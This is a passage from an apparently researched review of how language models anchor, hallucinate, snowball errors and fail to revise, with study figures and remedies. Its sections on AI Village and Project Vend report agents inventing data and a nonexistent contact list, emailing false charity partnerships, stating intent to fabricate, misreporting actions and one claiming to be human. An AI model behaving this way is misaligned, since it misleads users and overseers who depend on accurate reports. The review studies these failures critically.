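| Prime numbers | 339 | 36.9% | 374 | 92.5% |
| Senators | 153 | 64.1% | 435 | 74.3% |
| Flights | 410 | 96.6% | 442 | 94.3% |

The published averages are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. The ChatGPT average should be 66%, because the paper reports 68.6% for senators, but its own count, 98 of 153, gives 64.1%.

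In what Zhang and colleagues call *hallucination snowballing*, an early mistake leads the model to make others that it wouldn't otherwise make. Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Finding out whether a large number is prime takes more steps than a model can do while computing one token, so the first word was often a guess. Once the model had written "No", the most likely text to follow was a reason for "No". Choice-supportive bias also starts from an answer the model has already given, but it raises the model's confidence in that answer rather than adding new false claims.

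When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. This supports their explanation, since the models no longer had to answer first. The remaining errors could still lead to further errors. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then listed a third flight that it rejected in a separate session.

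The recognition rates may be too high, because rejecting a false claim counted as recognising it. A model that tended to answer "no" to all such questions would therefore appear to know that the claims were false. Asking about a matching set of true claims would have measured that tendency.

### Do newer models catch themselves?

Later experiments use different questions and measures, so they don't directly update the 67% and 87%. The closest is Yang and Jia's *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which tested whether models withdraw a wrong answer immediately after giving it. The models could do this but rarely did, even when they identified the same mistake in a separate conversation. A probe of the models' activations predicted when they would. They withdrew an answer only if the activations marked it as wrong while they were writing, and these readings often disagreed with other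 measures of the models' knowledge.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers from open models. A claim that followed a false claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. This pattern could arise without snowballing if false claims cluster around difficult subjects. It also held within answers that mixed true and false claims, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because one part of an answer can be harder than another.

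His conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is too strong. He measures how much the rate of false claims rises between the start and end of an answer, as a percentage of the starting rate. In one set of questions, that rise was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest, but they started from very different levels:

| Model | False claims at the start | False claims at the end |
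|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | about 28% |

The larger model's answers deteriorated more, but even at the end they contained far fewer false claims than the smaller model's. So when a capable model gives a long answer, an accurate opening is weak evidence that the later paragraphs are accurate too.

Software that looks for signs of uncertainty may also miss errors that follow other errors. One such method, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. In four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in the run. For example, once a model has written that a bakers' federation ran a survey, its samples may agree more closely about what the survey found. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in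 Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared semantic entropy with two other detectors and manually checked claims to which all three gave similar scores. All three were wrong about a large portion of these claims.

### When the model uses the detail again

An invented figure can be harder to recognise as invented a day later. The AI Village project gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, then sets them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Between April and December 2025 it ran 19 models on 16 goals. According to its review of the year, OpenAI's o3 habitually made up plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later treated the placeholders as real.

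A person who types a made-up price into a spreadsheet will probably remember doing so, but an agent has only its current context and its saved notes. If the baker's model enters €18,500 as a placeholder and doesn't label it, in a later session the model can't distinguish that figure from a price it looked up.

A wrong interpretation can persist in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and recorded the misclicks in its memory as software errors. AI Village says these records led it to expect that the next misclick would be a software error too. The agent spent two weeks treating itself as trapped and published a plea for help.

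Something similar can happen within a single reasoning trace. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, in false traces from a small DeepSeek-R1 model, later steps tended to draw on earlier false ones, which made the errors hard to correct. The model did sometimes flag a wrong step and attempt to correct it. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests for the same problem in conversations about images. In the third turn, the user asks a question that assumes something false about the image. If the model accepts the assumption, the user spends the next two turns asking for explanations or comparisons based on it. Models' answers tended to stay consistent with the conversation even when this contradicted the image.

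### When other models read it

Other models could catch an error missed by the model that made it, but they often know only what that model has told them. While AI Village's agents were organising an event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Every other agent accepted the claim, and each lost more than eight hours as a result. That was over four days of work, because the agents ran for two hours a day at that stage. AI Village later removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

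AI Village blames sycophantic agreement between the agents. The agents may also simply have adopted a claim that was in their context, as the models in Shapira and colleagues' experiments did when a false claim came from a neutral third party. We can't tell from the incident which explanation is right, and the two would call for different remedies. In either case, asking to open the list would have exposed the problem.

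A controlled experiment by Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, shows what happens when models pass work along a line. Four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, wrote financial reports:

1. A researcher extracted figures from company filings.
2. An analyst calculated changes and ratios from the researcher's figures.
3. A writer turned the analysis into a report of 300–500 words.
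4. A reviewer checked whether the report was consistent, without seeing the filings.

Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after the first step, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. They then tried to detect the errors at every stage in two ways. GPT-4o judged the text without sources, and a program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
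|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with a cost of $63.1 billion that the researcher reports as $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer praises the reasoning as sound. A reader would have to work back through the calculation to find the original mistake. Similarly, one model could use the baker's 94% to estimate low repair costs, and another could use those costs to justify a higher offer.

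In the final report, neither detector caught 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar say that these errors survived undetected, but some may no longer have been there to catch. When they ran a similar line of agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, about 39% of the altered figures never reached the final report. The fall from 72.0% to 50.9% therefore probably overstates how much harder the errors became to recognise.

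Stronger models catch more errors, but they still miss some when they can't see the source. Singh and Pawar gave five models the researcher's figures, where errors are easiest to spot, but not the filings. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%, with GPT-4o and two other models in between. The models caught 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts. A wrong percentage can look absurd, but a company's costs could plausibly be $71.2 billion or $63.1 billion, so a checker needs the filing to know which is right.

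### Looking for intent

AI Village's agents also sent false claims to people outside the project. During two outreach campaigns, one of them for a tool to help people find poverty benefits, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented details, including partnerships with charities and other non-governmental organisations. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

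The project's staff then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it, for instance by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. This count includes only fabrications with a stated intention. AI Village reports that agents also made self-serving false claims with no sign of intent in their reasoning, so someone who monitors reasoning traces for plans to deceive would miss those claims.

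AI Village found that agents from late 2025 were generally more truthful. Unlike GPT-5.2, the o3 agent often invented resources such as a phone or a budget. Progress was uneven, though, since the outreach campaigns with the false partnerships took place between October and December.

The project is, by its own description, "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It ran one copy of each model, and each copy built up its own memory, so another copy of o3 might never have claimed to have a contact list. The agents also influenced one another. These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do or which model is most prone to them. Newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

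### When a person reads it

Readers who see only a summary cannot check it against the original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) showed people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries written by a language model. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

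The press reported on this study, but an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (July 2025), causes some confusion because it doesn't contain the purchase experiment. Alessa and colleagues added the experiment after a reviewer objected that they had never tested whether altered content affects people's decisions. They presented the final version in December 2025.

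The experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. A model can do that without inventing anything, for example by leaving out a complaint about battery life. The gap between 84% and 52% therefore shows that a misleading tone can affect decisions, but it does not measure whether readers believe invented facts.

The gap also doesn't show the effect of a typical summary, because the team chose examples with extreme changes for its 70 participants, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In the July version's sample of Amazon reviews, only about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Summaries more often made a positive review neutral. Hotel reviews may differ, since *Soft Deception by Design* reports that AI summaries made them sound more positive, especially for bad hotels.

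Some of the gap might come from reading any summary, even an accurate one. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, found that AI summaries on Amazon increased purchases. Alessa and colleagues compared misleading summaries with original reviews. They would have needed a third group reading accurate summaries to separate the effect of the false tone from the effect of a short, tidy text.

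This study's abstract says people were 32% more likely to buy, but the difference was 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. The study's 60% hallucination rate comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news items from after their training were true, though Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* links it to questions about the reviews.

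Even in that test, the 60% doesn't seem to measure invented details. In the July version, three small models wrongly rejected 25%, 65% and 91% of true news items dated after their training. Those rates average 60.33%, the same figure as in the final abstract. If that is where the figure comes from, it mostly reflects old models rejecting news that was too recent to be in their training data.

None of these experiments varied how precise a false claim was, so they don't show whether "94% still ran after fifteen years" persuades a reader more than "most last a long time". A precise claim is easier to check, because the reader knows what to search for.

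Looking up a court citation can expose an invented one, but lawyers don't always do it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in a New York federal court, lawyers submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. The airline's lawyers exposed the citations when they looked for the cases and couldn't find them. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers who had submitted the brief filed more text from ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge fined those lawyers and their firm $5,000.

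Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check for invented details, but the baker has much less reason to check the survey, because it supports what the baker already believed about the oven. Alessa and colleagues suggest that a hallucination that agrees with a user's beliefs can strengthen those beliefs, though they didn't test this. If they are right, people will be least likely to check the invented details that match their expectations.

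## What do these failures do to practical decisions?

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight human biases in everyday judgments. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 multiple-choice scenarios with blanks, filled the blanks in 25 ways, and worded every version at five levels of detail. The models gave more than 2.8 million answers, of which 17.8% to 57.3%, depending on the model, matched the bias that the scenario targeted.

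In the paper's example of confirmation bias, someone with a fever and a sore throat assumes it's flu. The doctor says it might be strep throat but it's too early to tell, and asking for flu medicine counts as the biased answer. The belief here is the prompt's, not the model's. Averaged over the five levels of detail, about 37% of answers to the anchoring scenarios were biased, compared with 12% for confirmation bias. These are the rates for some of the models:

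| Model | Anchoring | Confirmation | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.9% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.4% | 0.8% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3% | 13.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.2% | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.9% | 8.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.7% | 0.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.7% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

Larger models were generally less biased, though the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters. But size predicted confirmation bias poorly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model almost never showed it, while the 72-billion version showed it in 8.6% of answers.

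More detail in the prompt reduced two biases but made another worse. Adding some context and a clear restatement of the task cut anchoring from 38.9% to 35.1% and confirmation bias from 13.0% to 10.4%, but further detail did not reduce either any further. The share of answers that blamed people's character rather than their circumstances rose from 33.3% with the shortest prompts to 47.7% at the third level of detail, though the paper's abstract gives the worst increase as only 8.8%.

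These rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how many decisions a bias changed. Malberg and colleagues compared each biased prompt with a neutral one, but Knipper and colleagues only counted biased answers, so a model that chose at random between flu and strep medicine would look biased half the time. An answer unrelated to the question counts as resisting the bias.

### A false detail in the case notes

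For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, sign or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the false detail.

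On average, the six models accepted something the prompt presupposed and invented specifics to go with it in 66% of cases. The programming models did the same with packages that don't exist. A cautionary prompt reduced the six models' average to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. The abstract also gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but GPT-4o's 23% falls outside that range.

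Omar and colleagues have since tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some of the prompts came from hospital discharge notes. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, warns that a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation from such a note as if it were standard care. He thinks the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

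Many of these errors would not change a patient's treatment. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 500 responses, 89.8% contained a hallucination by their broadest definition, but only 13.0% contained one they judged could alter treatment, such as detailed instructions for a protocol that doesn't exist. Most of the other responses with hallucinations included references that their software failed to verify, some of which may be real.

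The 13.0% rate depends on the mix of questions. Only 45 of the 100 contained something invented, and under the coding rules almost no other question could produce a serious error. If all 65 serious errors came from those 45, the rate for those questions would be 29%. The rules also excused most responses that contained any hedging phrase, even if the rest described the fictional protocol in full.

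### Diagnoses that come too soon

A model can also go wrong by settling on a diagnosis before it has the evidence, even when every detail in the case is true. *CLIMB* (2026) tests models on patients with more than one condition. In one experiment, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the consultation opened with the findings for one of them. GPT-5.6 identified the condition that came first about twice as often as the other. Its most common final answer contained only the first condition, although the prompt told it not to stop at one diagnosis.

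Anchoring on the opening findings would explain this. *CLIMB* also offers a more mechanical explanation. If a model treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive, any evidence for a second condition must lower the probability of the first, even though a patient can have both.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) had models rate the urgency of emergency cases at five points in each conversation between a nurse and a patient. Evidence that came after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the ratings. This fits anchoring, but the same result would occur if the models were simply bad at using the later evidence.

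Some models stay with an answer that is correct but too general. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models usually identified the right category of disease but didn't narrow it to the molecular subtype when later results called for it. The most frequent errors were stopping the search once something fitted and settling on a diagnosis too early.

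Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still picked a wrong option in 55–81% of 500 questions from one set and 53–82% of 490 from another. The models also gave inappropriate answers to 78% of 191 open questions that doctors wrote to provoke errors, compared with 30% of 861 less adversarial questions, so these rates depend heavily on how adversarial the questions are.

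Ending a consultation too early is a different fault from failing to revise a diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested cases where a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis before it had enough information. The researchers then gave the model more evidence until one of the ten candidate diagnoses was clearly right. The model gave that diagnosis the highest probability in 49.2–78.4% of cases. In those cases, it could use the missing evidence but had ended the consultation before seeing it. In the rest, it didn't rank the right diagnosis first even with sufficient evidence.

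Doctors make the same kinds of mistakes, and the terms for them come from medicine. But these figures compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a patient would be safer with a doctor.

### Buying and selling shares

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, asked six models whether to buy or sell shares in 427 large US companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fictional news about each company, and every item predicted that the price would rise or fall by exactly 5%. In the balanced version, a model saw equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell. It decided ten times for each company, with the items in random order, and received a score:

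preference = | buy decisions − sell decisions | / 10

A model that decides to buy nine times and sell once scores 0.8. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.96 for energy companies, so it nearly always made the same choice about a given company. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48, depending on the sector. A model that decided at random would average about 0.25 rather than 0, because ten random choices rarely split evenly, so GPT-4.1's choices were closer to random than its scores suggest.

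The score also doesn't show whether a model tends to buy or sell. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models preferred large companies, but higher scores for large companies show only that the models were more consistent about them. A model that always sold them would score as highly as one that always bought them.

The researchers then made the evidence against each model's preference stronger than the evidence for it. When all the evidence opposed the preference, every model reversed its decision almost every time. When two items supported the preference and three opposed it, reversals became much rarer, especially for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences. In another test, equal numbers of items supported and opposed the preference, but the opposing ones predicted a price change of 15% instead of 5%. Most models still reversed their decisions less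 than 60% of the time.

This is confirmation bias, because the models favoured evidence that agreed with what they had learned about the company in training. They didn't see their earlier decisions, so they weren't just keeping to them. Some of this preference could be reasonable, since a good record is a reason to discount a piece of bad news. But three predictions of a 5% fall outweigh two of a 5% rise, and the models had no other news to go on.

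Lee and colleagues warn that their design doesn't suit reasoning models, which could add up the percentages. They also give no figures for human investors.

### Haggling

In price negotiations, the anchor comes from someone who gains if it works. Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from the classified ads site Craigslist. In the ordinary version, neither side received advice about anchoring. In the second, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price, and in the third, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each version had 322 negotiations.

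They scored the buyer's result from its target price and a notional maximum. In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer $1,530. The formula puts the buyer's maximum at $2,244, so

buyer's utility = (2,244 − price) / (2,244 − 1,530)

In the ordinary version, the seller opened at $2,550 and GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,150, for a utility of 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, GPT-4o paid $2,450, for a utility of −0.29. The table gives averages over all the negotiations. GPT-4o was the seller for the first two buyers, and Qwen2.5 was the seller for the other two.

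| Buyer | Ordinary | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

High opening prices cost every buyer money. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces the effect, and it did for QwQ. The reasoning model o1 got better prices than GPT-4o throughout, but without a warning it lost just as much utility to a high opening price as GPT-4o did.

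GPT-4o judged its own results poorly. The researchers read 50 pairs of negotiations, and in 32 of them the buyer reported more satisfaction after facing the high opening price, although buyers paid more in that version. They suggest that the buyer treated the seller's concessions as a success. A company that asks its purchasing agent how a negotiation went could therefore be told that it went well even when the company paid more.

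The seller's own high opening price stays in its context, so it may have anchored the seller too and made it hold out for more. But the measure attributes the whole difference to the buyer. No people took part, so the paper's claim that models respond like humans rests on a comparison with earlier research.

### Ordering stock

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, do have human figures to compare with. In the newsvendor problem, a shopkeeper orders stock before knowing how much customers will want, and leftovers are worthless. Each unit in this experiment sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order *q* satisfies

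P(demand ≤ q) = (12 − cost) / 12

At a cost of 3, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9, it is 0.25 and the best order is 75. Three models placed orders for 15 rounds and received the actual demand figure after each one. The human figures come from an experiment Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

| | Average order, cost 3 | Average order, cost 9 | Reduction |
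|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

People adjusted too little when the cost tripled, and the models hardly adjusted at all. At the higher cost, GPT-4 overshot the best order by 70% more than people did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the average demand of about 150, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered more than 150 when the best order was 75. One of GPT-4o's orders at that cost was 230, which it justified as a way to balance profit and risk.

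The models reacted to the latest demand figure much more than people did. After the largest errors, GPT-4o moved its next order toward the latest demand 83–100% of the time, compared with 17–38% for people. Each round's demand was random, so the latest figure did not help predict the next one.

CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* reports that smarter models were more likely to act irrationally. It calls this a "paradox of intelligence", describing GPT-4 as the most sophisticated model and GPT-4o as a more efficient one that performed almost perfectly. But GPT-4o did well only when the prompt gave it the formula. Without the formula, its orders were about as bad as GPT-4's. When the prompt included the formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best ones and GPT-4's were off by 5 to 14. The weakest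 model, LLaMA-8B, was the furthest off, by up to 123. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4, so it is odd to treat GPT-4 as the more advanced of the two.

There is better support for a narrower finding, that GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right order and then changed it to manage risk, even when every possible order would have made a profit. A correct calculation in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that its decision will follow it. Zhi Chen, one of the paper's authors, told CUHK Business School that newer models are still biased, though not always for the same reasons.

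Calling these errors "human-like" can also be misleading. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises an experiment in which models often matched people's accuracy but varied much less from one attempt to the next. The models also reacted more sharply to small changes in the situation. If a hundred shopkeepers all use the same model to order stock, many may make the same error, whereas some of the errors they made on their own would cancel out.

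### Running a real shop

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name "Claudius". It lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now browse supplier websites, keep customer records, see what each item in stock had cost, and take payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before replying to requests. In the first phase, it had answered immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The research tended to make prices higher and waiting times longer. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes, and it could help with anchoring because the model no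 longer starts from a figure it made up. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

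Claudius still accepted claims without checking them. One employee said that a whole section of the company had voted to call the chief executive "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that Mihir was the new chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

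The project can't show which change made the shop profitable, because the model, tools and instructions all changed and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems come from training the model to be helpful. That would make them closer to sycophancy than to anchoring.

### How the failures could combine

The following example is invented. The bakery owner gives an agent web access and asks it to work out an offer for the used oven.

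1. The agent reads the asking price of €30,000 and notes that €27,000 seems fair.
2. It searches for reasons why this make holds its value. It doesn't search for common faults or recent sale prices, so it never finds the comparable ovens at €18,000.
3. None of the pages says how far sellers usually come down. The agent writes that such ovens sell for 90% of the asking price on average, and 90% of €30,000 is €27,000.
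4. The baker asks it to take another look. It improves the wording, adds a paragraph about the warranty and keeps the price, the one-sided research and the 90%.

The baker offers €9,000 too much. The final document contains research, a calculation and a review, but all three depend on the first guess.

Researchers have measured several of these links separately. Huang and colleagues, among others, measured how much a first number shifts an estimate. Jhaveri and colleagues measured how rarely models try cases that contradict their own guess. *MTDiag* (2026) gives a medical example of the same selective search. A patient reports a three-week headache, and the model asks only about migraine symptoms, and nothing that would point to giant cell arteritis, a dangerous inflammation of the arteries. Kumaran and colleagues measured the last link and found that models change an answer less often when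 they can see that they gave it.

The link between the one-sided search and the invented figure has the least evidence. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a search makes a model more likely to invent a number. Cox and colleagues did make models invent premises, but they did it artificially, by pushing the models' activations toward a wrong answer.

No published experiment appears to have followed one decision through all four steps either. Singh and Pawar tracked wrong figures through a line of four agents, but they had planted the errors themselves. The other agents in AI Village wasted hours on a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist, but one case doesn't show how often invented details mislead other agents. Multiplying the published rates together wouldn't show how often the whole chain occurs, because the rates come from different models and tasks, and the chain can break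 at any step. If the agent found the €18,000 sales, it might well drop its first guess, since the models in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* often favoured the right diagnosis once they had seen enough evidence.

Researchers could test for these failures directly by giving an agent the same purchase decision many times, with and without the asking price. They would then count the searches that could contradict its first estimate, look for a source for every figure, and record what changed when someone asked it to check again.

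## What reduces these failures?

In the bakery example, the agent reviewed its own work and kept the mistake, because being asked to look again gave it no new information. Telling a model what is wrong with its answer helps far more. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, humanities essays and questions from the California bar exam.

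### Telling the model what is wrong

Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about what a good answer contains. The model wrote an answer and then had four more rounds in which it could revise it. GPT-4.1 marked every version, and an answer passed only if it met every item. In one condition the model revised without help, and in another the prompt listed the items it had failed. Two models also revised with the full checklist, without being told which items they had failed.

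| Share of answers that passed | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| Fifth round, no help | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Fifth round, complete checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Fifth round, failed items listed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Over the five rounds, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell by 0.1 points without help and rose by 65.0 points when the prompt listed its failures. The checklist alone produced about two thirds of that gain. Both models could therefore repair many answers once they knew what to look for, and their main difficulty was finding the faults. When the prompt gave only half of the checklist, models handled those items well but still struggled with the rest. Small models also had trouble making the repairs. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1% with its failures listed.

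These figures probably overstate how well the models can repair an answer. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution as well as where to look. But the all-or-nothing marking hides some progress, because a revision that fixes three of four faults scores the same as one that fixes none.

Unaided revision sometimes helped. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law. DeepSeek-R1 mostly polished its answers. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first round, and in one example it confirmed in the third round that its solution was consistent and made no changes.

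This remedy requires someone to know what a good answer needs. The baker doesn't know the right price, but could still ask for three recent sale prices, the oven's age and a source for every figure. RefineBench used expert-checked lists on exam-style problems, so it is an inference that a user's own list would work as well.

Software can give the feedback when the requirements are precise. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tool-use tasks with rules, such as a maximum number of calls or a fixed order of steps. A program checked every step and described any violation. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the tasks without breaking a rule and another 19.3% after correcting its violations. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 18.2% and 6.3%.

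Even when given a precise description of the error, the models often failed to fix it. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, more than any other model, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. A task ends automatically when the model uses up its allowed rounds, so some violations can't be corrected, which may partly explain the failures. Ye and colleagues also suggest that some models used their longer reasoning to persist with a mistaken approach.

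### Fresh attempts and votes

A model's first answer can't influence its second if the first is hidden. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, hiding the answer removed the extra confidence that came from seeing it. The benefit comes from comparing several new attempts, since a single new attempt comes from the same model and prompt as the first answer and is no more accurate on average.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

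10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The majority is right 84% of the time if *p* is 0.7, but only 32% of the time if *p* is 0.4, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting reduces the effect of an unlucky sample, but it reinforces whatever answer the model tends to give. If the baker asks for five separate estimates and every prompt mentions €30,000, all five will tend to be too high.

Instead of counting votes, a model can read its own attempts and write a new answer from them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, compared the two methods on five sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 35.9% with one attempt and 39.4% with a vote among four, and combining the four attempts also gave 39.4%. The researchers then trained the model on solutions from larger models, half of which showed how to combine attempts:

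| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35.9% | 64.3% |
| Vote among four | 39.4% | 70.5% |
| Four attempts combined | 39.4% | 73.6% |

Most of the improvement already appeared in single attempts. Combining takes a fifth response, so the fairer comparison is with a vote among five, which scored 71.1%. Combining helped most in the cases where voting is weakest. When only one of the four attempts was right, the trained model found the right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. When all four were wrong, it still reached the right answer in 5.9% of cases. Untrained models with 14 billion parameters or more also tended to gain more from combining than smaller ones. All of these problems have a definite answer, unlike a question about the price of an oven.

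### Why copies of one model share errors

In a *debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, answer again and then vote. This is meant to let one copy catch another's mistake. Kim and Torr tested debate with four copies and two rounds, using one neutral wording of each question and two that leaned in opposite directions. They also tested their own method, MoLaCE. The table shows how often each model was right under all three wordings.

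| Test and model | No remedy | Debate | MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)** | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 29.9% | 12.1% | 59.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 20.8% | 0.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| **Multiple choice (MMLU)** | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 43.2% | 38.6% | 48.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.0% | 29.2% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 42.3% | 49.9% |
| **Yes or no (BoolQ)** | | | |
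| Mistral 7B | 56.2% | 58.5% | 78.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 36.1% | 39.2% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 52.5% | 69.4% |

Debate lowered the score in seven of the nine rows. The copies share the same parameters and prompt, so a leading question biases them all in the same direction. Each copy then reads the others' wrong answers, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next round. Four copies that have all seen the €30,000 figure are therefore much less informative than four independent valuers.

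The TruthfulQA results for debate are less certain than they look, because they probably come from 99 questions rather than the full 817. Eleven of the twelve published accuracy figures match, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 99.

Kim and Torr expect debate between different models to do better because those models should share fewer errors, but they didn't test this. AI Village's agents came from several companies, but all of them accepted o3's claim about a contact list. Using different models doesn't help if they all rely on the same unsupported statement.

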